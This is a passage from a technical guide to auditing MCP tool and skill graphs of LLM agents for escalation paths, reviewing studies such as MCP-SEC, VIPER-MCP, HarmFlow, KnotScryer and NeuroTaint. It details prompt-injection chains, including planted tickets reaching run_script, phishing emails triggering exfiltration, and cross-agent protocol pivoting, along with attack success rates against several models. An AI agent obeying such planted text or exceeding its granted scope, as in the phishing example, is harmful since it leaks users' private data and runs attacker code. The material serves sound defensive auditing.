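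By March 2026, developers had made five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. The charter of a Model Context Protocol group studying annotations gives the number as six. New fields could cover what the existing annotations leave out, but developers would still have to fill them in and might get them wrong.

### Three roles across 12,230 tools

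A language model can also read the descriptions and propose labels. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Parasites in the Toolchain* for 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. They were studying attacks in which planted text leads an agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker, and they defined one tool role for each stage of the attack.

| Role | What the tool can do | Example | Tools confirmed | Servers with such a tool |
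|---|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Fetch text that an attacker may control | fetch | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy access | Read local files or a user's private data | read_file | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | Send or publish text to an outside address | send_mail | 190 | 96 |

The researchers collected servers from the directories PulseMCP and MCP Market and from the GitHub list Awesome MCP Servers. They kept only those packaged to start directly with npx or uvx, two common program launchers. Their framework, MCP-SEC, connected to each server and retrieved its tools' names, descriptions and input formats. A language model then examined all of a server's tools together and wrote a summary, its reasoning and proposed roles for each tool. Three reviewers checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote.

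This stage flagged 5,666 tools. To verify them, the researchers ran tools inside Cursor, a coding application, using a program that typed requests naming each tool. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and outside text they controlled. A model and then the reviewers read the logs to see whether the outside text had entered the conversation, whether a tool had read a secret, or whether a secret had gone into an outgoing call. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools studied) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers). The paper's breakdown of servers by combination of roles adds up to 368, so the server counts contain a small error.

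The labels dropped in the fall from 5,666 to 1,062 may still be correct. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services that were hard to sign up for. Others depended on databases or desktop programs, and several would not run reliably. An auditor working on a single deployment usually has the necessary logins, and shouldn't remove a label just because a test failed for lack of access.

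Judged against the reviewers' decisions, about one in seven of the model's first labels was wrong (a precision of 85.5%), and the model missed about one in fifty of the correct labels (a recall of 98.0%). These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the reviewers saw its reasoning and proposed answer before deciding. Both the model and the reviewers also relied on the developer's description. By this measure, the model reads descriptions much as people do, but neither would notice a function that the description omits. The review took 71 hours, about 21 seconds per tool, which suggests that a company would have time to check every label on its own agents.

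Some published labels also look doubtful. The paper's table of the servers with the most risky tools lists nine of the 11 tools on a Hacker News server under the network access role and none under the ingestion role. But its discussion describes the same server as dense with ingestion tools, as one would expect for a news site.

Only 19 of the confirmed tools had more than one role, and two of those had all three, including one called execute-command. Most attacks would therefore need several tools. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains of three tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor with automatic approval on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a project planner and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers suspect that these were too unrelated for the model to use together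 naturally.

In a further test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. All four models date from 2025. The labels describe the tools, so they stay the same even if the next model produces different results.

The three roles are designed to describe data theft, and the researchers leave attacks that run commands or write files to future work. In the support example, the roles would fit read_ticket, query_customers and send_email, but not write_note. An auditor who ignored unlabelled tools would therefore miss the route from a ticket through a note to the administrator account.

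### Flows inside a single tool

A tool's description may also omit a privilege escalation path that lies entirely within that tool. The MCP server mcp-server-text-editor lets an agent view files and folders. When it receives the path of a folder, it checks only that the path is absolute (starts from the top of the file system) before inserting it into a shell command. A tool that appears to read files can therefore be made to run code. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, found this fault by tracing data through the server's source code.

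They separate two directions of flow. On the request side, an argument reaches a sensitive operation inside the server, such as a shell command, database query or web request. On the return side, outside text or private data ends up in the tool's result. An auditor can use request-side flows to find power that the tool's description omits, and return-side flows to judge how far to trust the output and how secret it is.

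Their program, MCP-BiFlow, first finds the code that handles each tool. General-purpose analysers often fail at this because MCP servers register their tools in many different ways. It then looks for flows in both directions:

I_op = R^f(S_req) ∩ R^b(K_op)

I_ret = R^f(S_ext) ∩ R^b(K_ret)

In the first line, S_req is the set of arguments in a request and K_op is the set of sensitive operations. R^f is everything that data from a source can reach, and R^b is everything that can feed a sink, found by tracing backwards from the sink. A possible flow must lie in both. The second line applies the same test to flows from outside content (S_ext) to the values the tool returns (K_ret). The program then discards flows that an effective guard blocks, and asks a language model about unclear cases.

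MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. The best of four competitors, MCPScan, found 11, and the widely used analyser CodeQL found one. The test included no safe servers, so it doesn't measure how often each program raises a false alarm. A scan of 15,452 code repositories then produced 549 groups of candidate flows. A strict manual review of these confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths led to code execution. The most common reason for rejecting a candidate in the first round of review was that the user's input did not control the target of the request.

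All 118 confirmed paths end at a sensitive operation, so the scan provides little evidence about return-side flows on their own. Many return-side flows are not faults. For example, a tool for reading web pages has to return text that strangers wrote, so the developer has nothing to fix, but the auditor still needs a trust label for the tool.

A single tool can both take in untrusted data and act on it. The server search-solodit-mcp fetches public security reports and evaluates the response as program code. If an attacker controlled that response, their code would run as soon as the agent requested the report, and they would not need to mislead the model. For query_customers, the auditor should check whether the code inserts the filter text directly into a database command. If it does, a malicious filter might alter records, and the tool would need a power label despite its harmless description.

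### Confirming a flow by running the server

Code analysis can show that an argument might reach a dangerous function, but an agent may never supply an argument that gets there. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines code analysis with live runs. The analysis identifies a possible flow and the tool that contains it. A language model then writes requests intended to make an agent use that tool, and revises them according to how far the previous attempt got. Monitoring code inside the server records whether the argument reached the dangerous function. The researchers found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories and observed the effect of each.

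They also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged free of such faults. VIPER-MCP missed ten of the vulnerable servers (7.7%) and raised no false alarms. A Cisco scanner, which used a language model to judge tools from their descriptions, missed 95 (73.1%) and wrongly flagged 32 safe servers (24.6%). The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because the researchers had used it to find 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Even if all ten misses were among the other 63, its miss rate on those would be 15.9%, far below Cisco's overall rate.

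Cisco's result doesn't contradict the 98.0% recall in Zhao and colleagues' study, which covered the job a tool's description gives it. A model can identify that well from the description. Sun and colleagues looked for faults in the code, which a description seldom reveals.

VIPER-MCP would be a poor source of power labels for run_script. It looks for three kinds of fault: injected commands, web requests to unintended addresses, and access to files outside the permitted folder. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands, because running a command is expected behaviour for them. A tool-graph audit has to include these tools, because a tool that works as designed can still be the last step of an escalation path.

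### Blank labels

An empty scan report may mean that the scanner found no problems or that it could not inspect the server. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that labels servers in two ways. Its static analyser searches source code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest abilities such as writing files or running commands. Its sandbox starts the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs, and records the commands, files and network connections the server uses.

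The researchers tried both on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones. It gave those seven a risk score of 0.0 because it cannot analyse JavaScript. They included the worst server in the set, which lets a caller execute arbitrary code, and anyone who read only the score would have ranked it among the safest.

The sandbox caught all seven servers but gave five of them the same score, 60.7, although their intended faults ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. It may have been responding to something the servers had in common, such as the way they start up, and not to the individual faults. The test included no safe servers, so the results can't show which.

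Live tests may also find nothing because of the model that runs them. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and judge VIPER-MCP's attacks, the tests triggered a fault in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model refused to write the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini in the same role, they triggered a fault in 83 to 88 of the servers.

Each label needs three possible values: yes, no and unknown. The path search should treat "unknown" as "yes", and the auditor should write "no" only with a reason, such as a reading of the code or a limit on the credential. If two labelling methods disagree, the auditor should keep the more dangerous label until somebody has checked it. These rules can give the auditor extra paths to examine, but a wrong "no" can hide every path that depends on that label.

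A sandbox test of run_script can easily produce a wrong "no" because the result depends on which note the tester chose. If the note only cleared some temporary files, the sandbox would record a few deletions and no network traffic. The next note could use the same administrator account to copy the customer database to an outside address.

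## Deciding which outputs can reach which inputs

The labels show which tools bring in text from strangers and which can do damage. The auditor then connects the tools with edges. An edge from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can affect a later call to the second. The quality of the audit depends largely on this step, because the path search can follow only these edges. A missing edge hides every path that depends on it, without any sign in the results, while an unnecessary edge only means someone has to check a path that turns out not to exist.

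Leaving out an edge is therefore the worse mistake, but an auditor who draws every possible edge soon has too many to check. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, so the support agent's six tools give 30 pairs. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated set of online services whose 914 tools give 834,482 pairs.

### Assuming that everything connects

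A cautious auditor starts by assuming that any output can affect any later call, since every result enters the model's context. The model can summarise a result, translate it, extract a number from it, or respond to it by calling a tool it would not otherwise have called.

Assuming that every output can reach every input may be good enough for an agent with a handful of tools. But the resulting graph contains no more information than the tools' labels. Any agent with an entry point and a tool that runs code would have a one-step path between them, and an auditor can find that combination without a graph by using a checklist such as Meta's Rule of Two.

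Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how many false alarms this kind of rule produces. They recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files, making outbound network connections or starting programs, and listed ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and making outbound connections. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, 651 had no forbidden combination on their own. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs. The rule flagged 47,075 of them (22.25%) because the two skills together had a forbidden combination, without checking whether anything could pass from one skill to the other.

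Two language models and then a human reviewer examined 200 of the flagged combinations. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of all flagged combinations are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Roughly four in five were false alarms. Some of these come from the capability records, which a program produced by searching for patterns in text and code, so better records would reduce them even if the rule stayed the same. At the estimated rate, one registry contains about 14,400 real risks that a review of single skills would have missed.

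### Matching data types

An auditor can remove edges with almost no computation by comparing the fields that one tool returns with the fields that another requires. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026), which uses a graph to help agents choose tools, calls this parameter matching. It works only for tools that declare usable types, and MCP servers don't have to declare an output format. For the other tools, a language model guesses what one tool needs, checks whether another could plausibly supply it, and writes a query to try the combination out.

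Where types do exist, many of them are just text. *Firefly* (2026), which uses a tool graph to generate training tasks for agents, does not rely on type matching alone because two text fields may be unrelated. Instead, a language model judges each candidate pair from the tools' descriptions and input formats. The resulting graph has about 83,000 edges, with an average of 88 leaving each tool, and the model had at least medium confidence in 64,000 of the edges. *AgentRaft* (2026), a program that looks for excessive data sharing, uses types to propose edges and a model to validate them.

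An auditor should be wary of borrowing such a filter. Firefly needs pairs of tools that make sense together, but an attacker isn't limited to those. A model-based filter would probably drop the edge from a weather report to a payment tool, yet an instruction planted in the report could still lead to a payment. Relatedness may affect how often an attack succeeds. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the chain that ended in a music collection never worked. That would be a reason to check unlikely edges later rather than delete them.

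Types also restrict an agent less than they restrict an ordinary program. An ordinary program will fail if it passes a paragraph to an integer field, but a language model can find "note seventeen" in the paragraph and put 17 in the field.

### Matching effects to preconditions

Jung and colleagues draw edges according to what each tool changes and what each tool needs. Their program looks for sequences of tool calls that cause harm while an agent carries out an innocent request. A language model reads the description of each tool t and lists its preconditions P (what must be true before the call), its effects E (the information or changes it produces), and the harms it might cause. The program then connects two tools if an effect of one can establish a precondition of the other:

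D = {(tᵢ, tⱼ) : (E(tᵢ) × P(tⱼ)) ∩ R ≠ ∅}

D is the set of edges, and R is the set of effect–precondition pairs that the model classifies as matching. For example, a file-sharing tool requires an existing document, a recipient, and an account with permission to change who can see the document. A tool that creates documents can meet the first requirement, but a tool that reads them cannot meet the third, because reading a document does not grant permission to share it.

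The result, called the HarmFlow graph, has 29,367 edges between 914 tools, or about 3.5% of the possible pairs. The rule finds some connections that type matching misses. In the support example, write_note returns only a status message, which no other tool needs. But it also creates a note, and run_script needs a note to run, so the rule would connect the two tools.

The rule can miss a connection when a tool's preconditions already hold. Suppose a ticket leads the support agent to run a maintenance script that staff saved months ago. The note and the administrator account that run_script needs already exist, so the ticket supplies neither, and the rule may not produce an edge. An edge also doesn't guarantee that the next call will work, because the tool may have other preconditions.

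When an agent gets stuck partway along a path, HarmFlow revises the blocked tool's preconditions and redraws its edges. In one run, a query to the note-taking service Notion failed because it lacked an authenticated data source. HarmFlow added steps for authentication and lookup, and in the next attempt the agent posted a company's treasury holdings to a channel with 214 members. Revised paths caused harm in 15.5% of cases, so a path that fails in an auditor's test may only be missing an earlier step.

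Jung and colleagues did not compare HarmFlow's edges with a correct list, so nobody knows how many are wrong or missing. Of 1,000 scenarios built from the graph for four target models, 192 ended in harm. That figure depends on the edges, on how well a language model wrote each scenario, and on how readily the target models complied.

### KnotScryer's four conditions

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent can carry a particular output to a particular input. One of its examples combines two ClawHub skills, one that reads projects and issues on the code-hosting service GitLab and one that installs and runs a project. An attacker who writes instructions in a public issue can get the agent to install and run a project of the attacker's choice.

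Their program, KnotScryer, summarises what each skill takes in, returns and affects, using both its written instructions and its scripts. It then adds an edge from an output o to an input i of another skill only if four conditions hold:

(o, i) ∈ E_handoff ⟺ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

| Condition | Plain reading | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The input accepts this type of data, directly or through a listed conversion, such as a web address used as text | A type with no listed conversion |
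| Observable | The agent can see the output | A security scanner that writes its results to a local log outside the agent's view |
| Controllable | The agent can supply the input | A skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have |
| Evidenced | The skills' files support the claims that the agent can see the output and supply the input | A guess from the description alone |

An edge in this graph means only that a channel exists. A skill that reads documents can pass text to one that summarises them without harm, so KnotScryer needs separate search policies to decide which paths are dangerous.

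To keep the graph manageable, KnotScryer compares only outputs and inputs of compatible types. It also limits the number of edges leaving each output, giving priority to those that lead to dangerous operations. The limit makes sense when there are thousands of skills, but it can leave real flows out of the graph.

For the support agent, Observable and Controllable remove nothing, because every tool returns its result to the agent and lets the agent fill in its inputs. They would matter if the company changed send_email to take its address from the ticket system, because the agent could no longer supply the address. A malicious ticket might still affect the email's wording but could not make the agent choose another recipient.

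### Copied content and swayed choices

One output can affect a later call in several ways, and a guard against one may not stop another. The rules so far don't distinguish between them. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of flow: explicit content propagation, implicit control influence and asynchronous provenance reuse.

In explicit propagation, content from the output appears in the later call, possibly reworded. In the paper's example, a web page contains a confidential note about a patient and a hidden instruction to rewrite the note in polished language and include it in a research memo. The agent's memo describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment without quoting the page, so a filter that looked for matching sentences would miss the disclosure.

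In implicit control influence, a tool's output affects whether the agent makes a call, or which call it makes, but none of the output's content appears in the call. This resembles Denning's implicit flow. Cai and colleagues define it with a thought experiment in which the output is replaced with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". If the call disappears or its arguments change, the original output had an influence.

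The main example doesn't fit the definition well. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent calls a sending tool when it would normally have called one that runs code. The search result changed the agent's choice of tool, but it also supplied the address in the call, so content was copied too. The support agent is a clearer case. Suppose a customer complains in a ticket that the website is slow, and the agent responds by running a clean-up script. The call contains only a note number that the customer never mentioned, so nothing in it was copied from the ticket.

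Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios to see how often each kind of evidence matters. Half had a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. In 40 of those 200, the main evidence was that the call depended on the source, not that content had been copied. An existing system called FIDES, which treats a path between the source and the tool as strong evidence of a flow, wrongly flagged 106 of the 200 scenarios that had no real flow and missed 92 of the real flows. The researchers' own program, NeuroTaint, wrongly flagged 16 and missed 13. Because they designed both the test and the program, NeuroTaint might do worse on someone else's test.

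NeuroTaint also needs the log of a finished run, so it cannot draw edges for an agent that has not run yet. FIDES's false alarms are still relevant to the auditor's graph, because two tools can have an edge between them and appear in the same run without any data passing from one to the other.

### Carriers and other agents

Asynchronous provenance reuse, Cai and colleagues' third kind of flow, passes through a carrier, a store that keeps one tool's output until another tool reads it. In their example, an agent saves a confidential sales forecast in its memory on the first day. On the fourth day, the user asks for a report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. Someone who examined only one session's log would see nothing wrong. Identifying the carrier shows how the content travels, but the auditor still has to check how the agent uses it. The agent can copy a saved note word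 for word into an email, or the note can influence only the agent's decisions.

Planted text can also reach a tool through another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a phone with one agent for text messages and another for settings. A user asks the messaging agent to read a new message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The messaging agent has no tool for removing apps, but it forwards the request to the settings agent, which has one. AgentFlow handles this case because Wang and colleagues treat data flow as transitive, so their query can follow planted text through several agents.

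*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) uses a wider definition, drawing an edge between two skills if anything the first produces, including an endorsement, affects the agent's judgement of the second. In the support example, a note that operations had approved a script would contain no command, but it might lead the agent to run a script it would otherwise have refused. An auditor who checks only where text can be copied would miss this effect.

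Agents may use one protocol for tools and another, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, to delegate work to each other. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint, describes attacks that enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between protocols to gain abilities available only through another. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the mechanism in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"). An agent that reads planted text may pass it on as an ordinary task, and the receiving agent trusts the request because it came from another agent, though it might have refused the same request from an outsider.

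The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks of this kind on systems from several large organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports his claim that Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city had all fixed the same flaw. The flaw was a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. According to iXBT, the flaw in Google's database server had a severity of 8 out of 10, while one in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7.

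Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, cited in the same iXBT report, regards protocol pivoting as a type of prompt injection. The auditor's task is the same under either name. An auditor who graphs MCP tools and the agents' conversations separately will leave out the edges between them.

### The support agent's 13 edges

The support agent's graph begins with all 30 pairs. The auditor then applies a simple type rule that any tool that returns text can fill any input that accepts text. Four tools return text (read_ticket, query_customers, read_note and run_script), and three accept it (query_customers, write_note and send_email). That makes 12 combinations, or 11 edges after excluding the one that connects query_customers to itself.

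The inventory's store column supplies two more. The write_note tool saves text in the notes database, and both read_note and run_script read from it.

| Output of | Can fill a text input of | Can reach through the note store | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | query_customers, write_note, send_email | None | 3 |
| query_customers | write_note, send_email | None | 2 |
| write_note | None | read_note, run_script | 2 |
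| read_note | query_customers, write_note, send_email | None | 3 |
| run_script | query_customers, write_note, send_email | None | 3 |
| send_email | None | None | 0 |

Without the store edges, nothing in the graph leads to run_script, because its only input is a number and the type rule doesn't allow any tool's text to fill it. The search would be correct about the graph, but the agent's most dangerous tool would look unreachable. KnotScryer would probably miss run_script in the same way, because Li and colleagues exclude flows through shared files and other external state. HarmFlow's rule would probably avoid this error.

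The type rule misses cases where text influences which number the agent chooses. A ticket could mention note 17, or describe a problem that leads the agent to choose that note on its own. Counting this influence for every tool that returns text would add nine edges to the graph, for a total of 22. The eight pairs still excluded all start from write_note or send_email, whose status messages seem too short to contain an instruction. The auditor should check this, since an error message may repeat part of the tool's input.

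The 13 edges in the smaller graph show whose words can end up inside a script, and the nine added in the larger one show who else can affect which script runs. An outsider who can only affect the choice might start an existing maintenance job at a bad moment. To run a script of their own, an attacker needs their text in a note and a later call that names the note. The ticket could lead the agent to make that call, or an employee could innocently ask for the note by number. The auditor should record the nine edges as a separate kind so that they don't obscure the others.

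The count also leaves out edges that depend on what a script might change. A script with administrator permissions could edit tickets or notes, changing what read_ticket and read_note return later. These edges start from a tool that already runs code as an administrator, so an outsider doesn't need them to gain that access. They would matter to an auditor who wanted to know how long an attack could last.

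### KnotScryer's results

Li and colleagues tested their four conditions on a much larger collection, all 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean on 18 May 2026. KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains among them. The researchers then attacked every chain in three agent frameworks, using three language models in each. They planted text where a chain's first skill would read it and gave the agent a general task that called for that skill. They counted an attack as a success if the agent went on to execute the chain's last skill within two attempts.

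| Framework | GLM-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.2% | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| OpenClaw | 71.7% | 92.3% | 51.1% |
| OpenCode | 93.0% | 68.0% | 96.9% |

The average rate over the nine combinations was 79.2%. No model was safest in every framework, and GPT-5.5 had both the highest rate and the lowest. Li and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because more attempts might have succeeded where two failed. The rates are lower bounds on the share of chains that can ever work, but they may overstate the chance that a single attempt works, since a chain counted as a success if at least one of two attempts succeeded.

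The attacker also had the advantage of knowing which skills the user had installed. In the paper's detailed example, a phishing email asks an agent to compile some audit figures and send them to the attacker, and it can therefore name the skill the agent should use, cold-email-engine. An auditor should assume the attacker has this knowledge, since popular skills are easy to guess. But the success rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker who has to guess would succeed.

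When the researchers removed cold-email-engine and repeated the attack, the agent refused to send anything. They conclude that the danger came from the combination of skills, but one example is weak evidence. Wang, Qian and colleagues got a different result when they asked models directly to perform a harmful action and varied only the installed skills. The models complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when no skills were installed. Removing a skill does not always remove the edge, because agents often have general tools such as a command shell.

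### Comparing KnotScryer with simpler rules

Li and colleagues compared KnotScryer with two simpler methods. Tag-match gives skills coarse risk labels and connects any source of risk to any skill that could act on it. Graph-only connects inputs and outputs of compatible types. The researchers drew 500 random candidates from each method and attacked them in all three frameworks with GLM-5.1. The success rates were 16.5% for tag-match and 18.2% for graph-only, compared with 85.6% for KnotScryer's chains.

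The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the four conditions. The baseline candidates came from a subset of 1,062 popular skills, while KnotScryer's 612 chains came from the full collection. KnotScryer's chains had passed two further checks, including one in which a language model judged whether a sensible task could connect the skills. The paper mentions no such check for the baseline candidates. Some of the difference may come from the choice of skills or from the model's screening.

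A fairer comparison uses only the popular skills, where KnotScryer found 13 candidates and each one worked in at least one framework. The paper doesn't report the same measure for the baselines, but its totals imply that between 41% and 49% of tag-match's candidates worked in at least one framework, and between 44% and 55% of graph-only's. KnotScryer's candidates still look much better, though the difference is smaller than the one between 85.6% and 16.5%.

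The same totals suggest that KnotScryer may miss many working connections. Tag-match made 829,462 connections among the popular skills. Its candidates did worst in OpenCode, where eight of the 500 sampled worked. If the sample is representative, even that rate implies about 13,000 working connections, or between 4,000 and 22,000 allowing for sampling error. KnotScryer reported 13. Many of the others may be near-duplicates or do little damage, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure recall, the share of real chains that their program finds, because nobody has a complete list.

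They also removed the conditions one at a time, again on the popular skills.

| Conditions | Candidates | Success rate with GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 13 | Every candidate worked in at least one framework |
| Without Observable | 126 | 40.0% |
| Without Controllable | 103 | 33.2% |

Each condition removes many false candidates but also, it seems, dozens of real ones. The researchers present the lower success rate without each condition as proof that both are indispensable, but dropping one leaves about 50 working chains (40.0% of 126) and dropping the other leaves about 34 (33.2% of 103), compared with at most 13 when all four conditions apply. An agent might open a log file that KnotScryer treated as hidden, for instance, or the program might have missed that a skill displays its output.

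This trade-off may suit somebody scanning a marketplace of thousands of skills, because people will act on a short list that is nearly all correct. An auditor responsible for one agent has fewer tools to check and more to lose from a missed path. They can use the four conditions to decide which edges to check first, and keep each of the others in the graph until somebody has confirmed that the output cannot reach the input.

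Li and colleagues also checked whether examining skills one at a time would have been enough. A second scanner, made by Cisco, had rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). These chains are the clearest evidence that some risks appear only when an auditor looks at the connections between skills. Another 522 chains contained at least one skill rated unsafe, and six had incomplete ratings. A company that refused every skill the scanner flagged would have broken those 522 chains without drawing a graph, but it might also have lost many useful skills, and the warnings would not have shown which combinations were dangerous.

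## Searching the graph for escalation paths

In the support agent's graph, an auditor who starts at read_ticket and follows the edges can reach all five other tools. A ticket could therefore influence any of them, but the auditor still can't tell which calls to worry about. An ordinary reply to a customer uses the same edge as an email that leaks another customer's records, and the edge remains even if a manager has to approve every email. AgentFlow's query has this weakness because it reports paths that cross an approval step. A useful search must track what the flow carries at each step and whether a guard has stopped it.

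### A formal definition

Take a chain of tools v₀ → v₁ → … → vₖ in which each consecutive pair has an edge in the graph. The flow along the chain carries a set of marks. Two are enough for the support agent: "outsider", for text that an outsider wrote or influenced, and "private", for data that is private to somebody other than that outsider. The marks change along the chain as follows:

c₀ = K ∪ L(v₀)

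aᵢ = gᵢ(cᵢ₋₁)

cᵢ = aᵢ ∪ L(vᵢ)

K is the set of marks on what the agent's context already contains, and L(v) is the set that tool v's output adds. The guard gᵢ on the edge into vᵢ can remove marks or end the chain by blocking the call. Without a guard, all marks pass through. The set of marks that arrives at vᵢ is aᵢ, and the set that the flow carries afterwards is cᵢ.

The chain is an escalation path if v₀ is an entry point and

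R(vₖ) ⊆ aₖ

where R(v) is the set of marks that makes a call to v a privileged action. For run_script, R is {outsider}, because no outsider may influence what runs under the administrator account. For send_email it is {outsider, private}, since an ordinary reply is not a privileged action. A tool without an R cannot end an escalation path. The auditor gives write_note none, since saving notes about tickets is part of the agent's job.

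If the company adds a filter that reliably removes other customers' details from outgoing email, the edges into send_email remain, but the private mark no longer reaches it, so the chains that end there are no longer escalation paths. If the filter misses some details, the auditor should search as though it did not exist and account for its partial protection when ranking the results.

### Searching with a policy state

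KnotScryer, Li and colleagues' program for finding dangerous combinations of skills, uses a small state machine in place of sets of marks. Each security policy defines where tracking starts, which operations it forbids and what makes a path safe. As the search moves through the graph, it keeps one of five states for the policy. Under the data exfiltration policy, the states have these meanings:

| State | What has happened on the path |
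|---|---|
| Initial | The search has not yet passed any private data |
| Tracking | The path has passed an output marked private |
| Propagation | The private data has reached an input that the agent can fill |
| Violation | The data has reached a network send that nobody authorised |
| Safe | The path has met sanitization, declassification or explicit authorisation, or the data stays local |

The search moves from node v in state q to node v′ in state q′ under this rule:

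((v, q), (v′, q′)) ∈ Δ ⟺ (v, v′) ∈ E ∧ q′ = δ(q, σ(v, v′))

Δ is the set of permitted moves. For each move, the graph must have an edge from v to v′, and the policy's transition function δ must give q′ as the next state. δ takes as inputs the current state and σ, the security details of that step, such as how sensitive the data is, where it came from and whether anyone authorised the operation.

The program begins with a list of outputs that meet the policy's starting condition. It takes an entry from the list and saves the chain if its state is Violation. Otherwise it follows every outgoing edge and computes the new state. It drops Safe branches and those that repeat an origin and state already recorded at that node, then adds the rest to the list. Li and colleagues have each entry record which skill and output the data came from, because data from two skills may reach the same place by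 routes that different people are responsible for fixing.

They supply four policies. The last column applies them to the support agent, assuming the auditor has added the edges through the notes database, since KnotScryer would leave them out.

| Policy | Starts from | Forbidden end | What stops it | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | Unauthorised network send or other external destination | Sanitization, declassification or explicit authorisation | Customer records reach send_email |
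| Indirect prompt injection | Untrusted content from the internet or third parties | The agent's context or the execution of a task | Sanitization or isolation from the context | A ticket's text enters the context |
| Code execution propagation | Code or commands | A shell or the execution of a task by the agent | Explicit authorisation | A script in a ticket reaches run_script |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | A write to memory, configuration or other lasting state | Sanitization or authorisation to write | A false claim in a ticket reaches write_note |

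None of these policies quite matches the definition of an escalation path. The exfiltration policy doesn't check whether an outsider influenced the call, so it would report query_customers → send_email even for an agent that never read a ticket. That agent could leak records by mistake, which the company would want to know, but no outsider would have gained a power. Taken literally, the prompt injection policy would report every ticket the agent reads, because each one enters the context, whether or not it gives an outsider a power. The code policy applies only to sources that count as code, so it could miss a ticket, which looks like ordinary text until run_script executes it. An auditor using this policy should treat any free text as possible code if it can reach a tool that executes it.

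Adding a policy requires new starting conditions and transitions but no change to the graph or the search. For the support agent, the auditor could write a policy that starts from outsiders' text and tracks whether the flow has picked up private data.

The Safe state also needs care, because a wrong entry hides a path completely. In Li and colleagues' phishing example, the user asked the agent to check some emails and "handle what's needed", and the agent took this as general permission to follow the instructions in the phishing email. An auditor should therefore not count an open-ended request as explicit authorisation. Approval should make a path safe only if the approver can see the recipient and content of the particular call.

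### The cost of the search, and what limits can hide

Listing every path soon becomes impossible. If an agent has 20 tools and each connects to every other, there are about 17 quadrillion simple paths (paths that visit no tool twice) between any two of them. A state search avoids most of this work by examining each combination of node and state once. For r policies with |Q| states each, on a graph with |V| nodes and |E| edges, Li and colleagues give an approximate cost of

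O(r|Q|(|V| + |E|))

For the support agent, which has four policies, five states, six tools and 13 edges, the expression gives 4 × 5 × (6 + 13) = 380 basic steps. For the popular skills in Li and colleagues' study, building the graph took 77.0 seconds and searching it took 20.9 seconds. That graph had roughly 154,000 edges, judging by the paper's totals.

The formula applies when paths from different origins can share a state. KnotScryer keeps separate states for each origin, so a node that data from 50 origins can reach may need up to 50 copies of each state. Merging paths reduces the computation but loses alternative routes. Two routes lead from read_ticket to run_script, both through write_note. A search that merges them there reports only one, and if the company blocks that route before write_note, the other stays open, so the auditor has to repeat the search after each fix.

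KnotScryer also limits the depth of each path and the number of chains it collects for each policy. A depth limit of one step would hide both routes to run_script, and a limit of two would find only the shorter one. Low depth limits are especially likely to hide delayed attacks, because saving text to a store and reading it back takes two steps. If the number of chains is limited, one busy entry point can fill the quota with similar results before the search reaches a different kind of attack, so what the auditor sees depends on the search order.

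A single agent's graph, unlike a marketplace's, is usually small enough to search without a quota and with a depth limit as large as the number of node-state combinations. If a limit stops the search, the auditor should record that, because the unexamined part of the graph may contain more paths.

### The support agent's ten paths

Two simple paths lead from read_ticket to run_script and eight lead to send_email. Five of those eight pass through query_customers. The table leaves out read_ticket because every path starts there.

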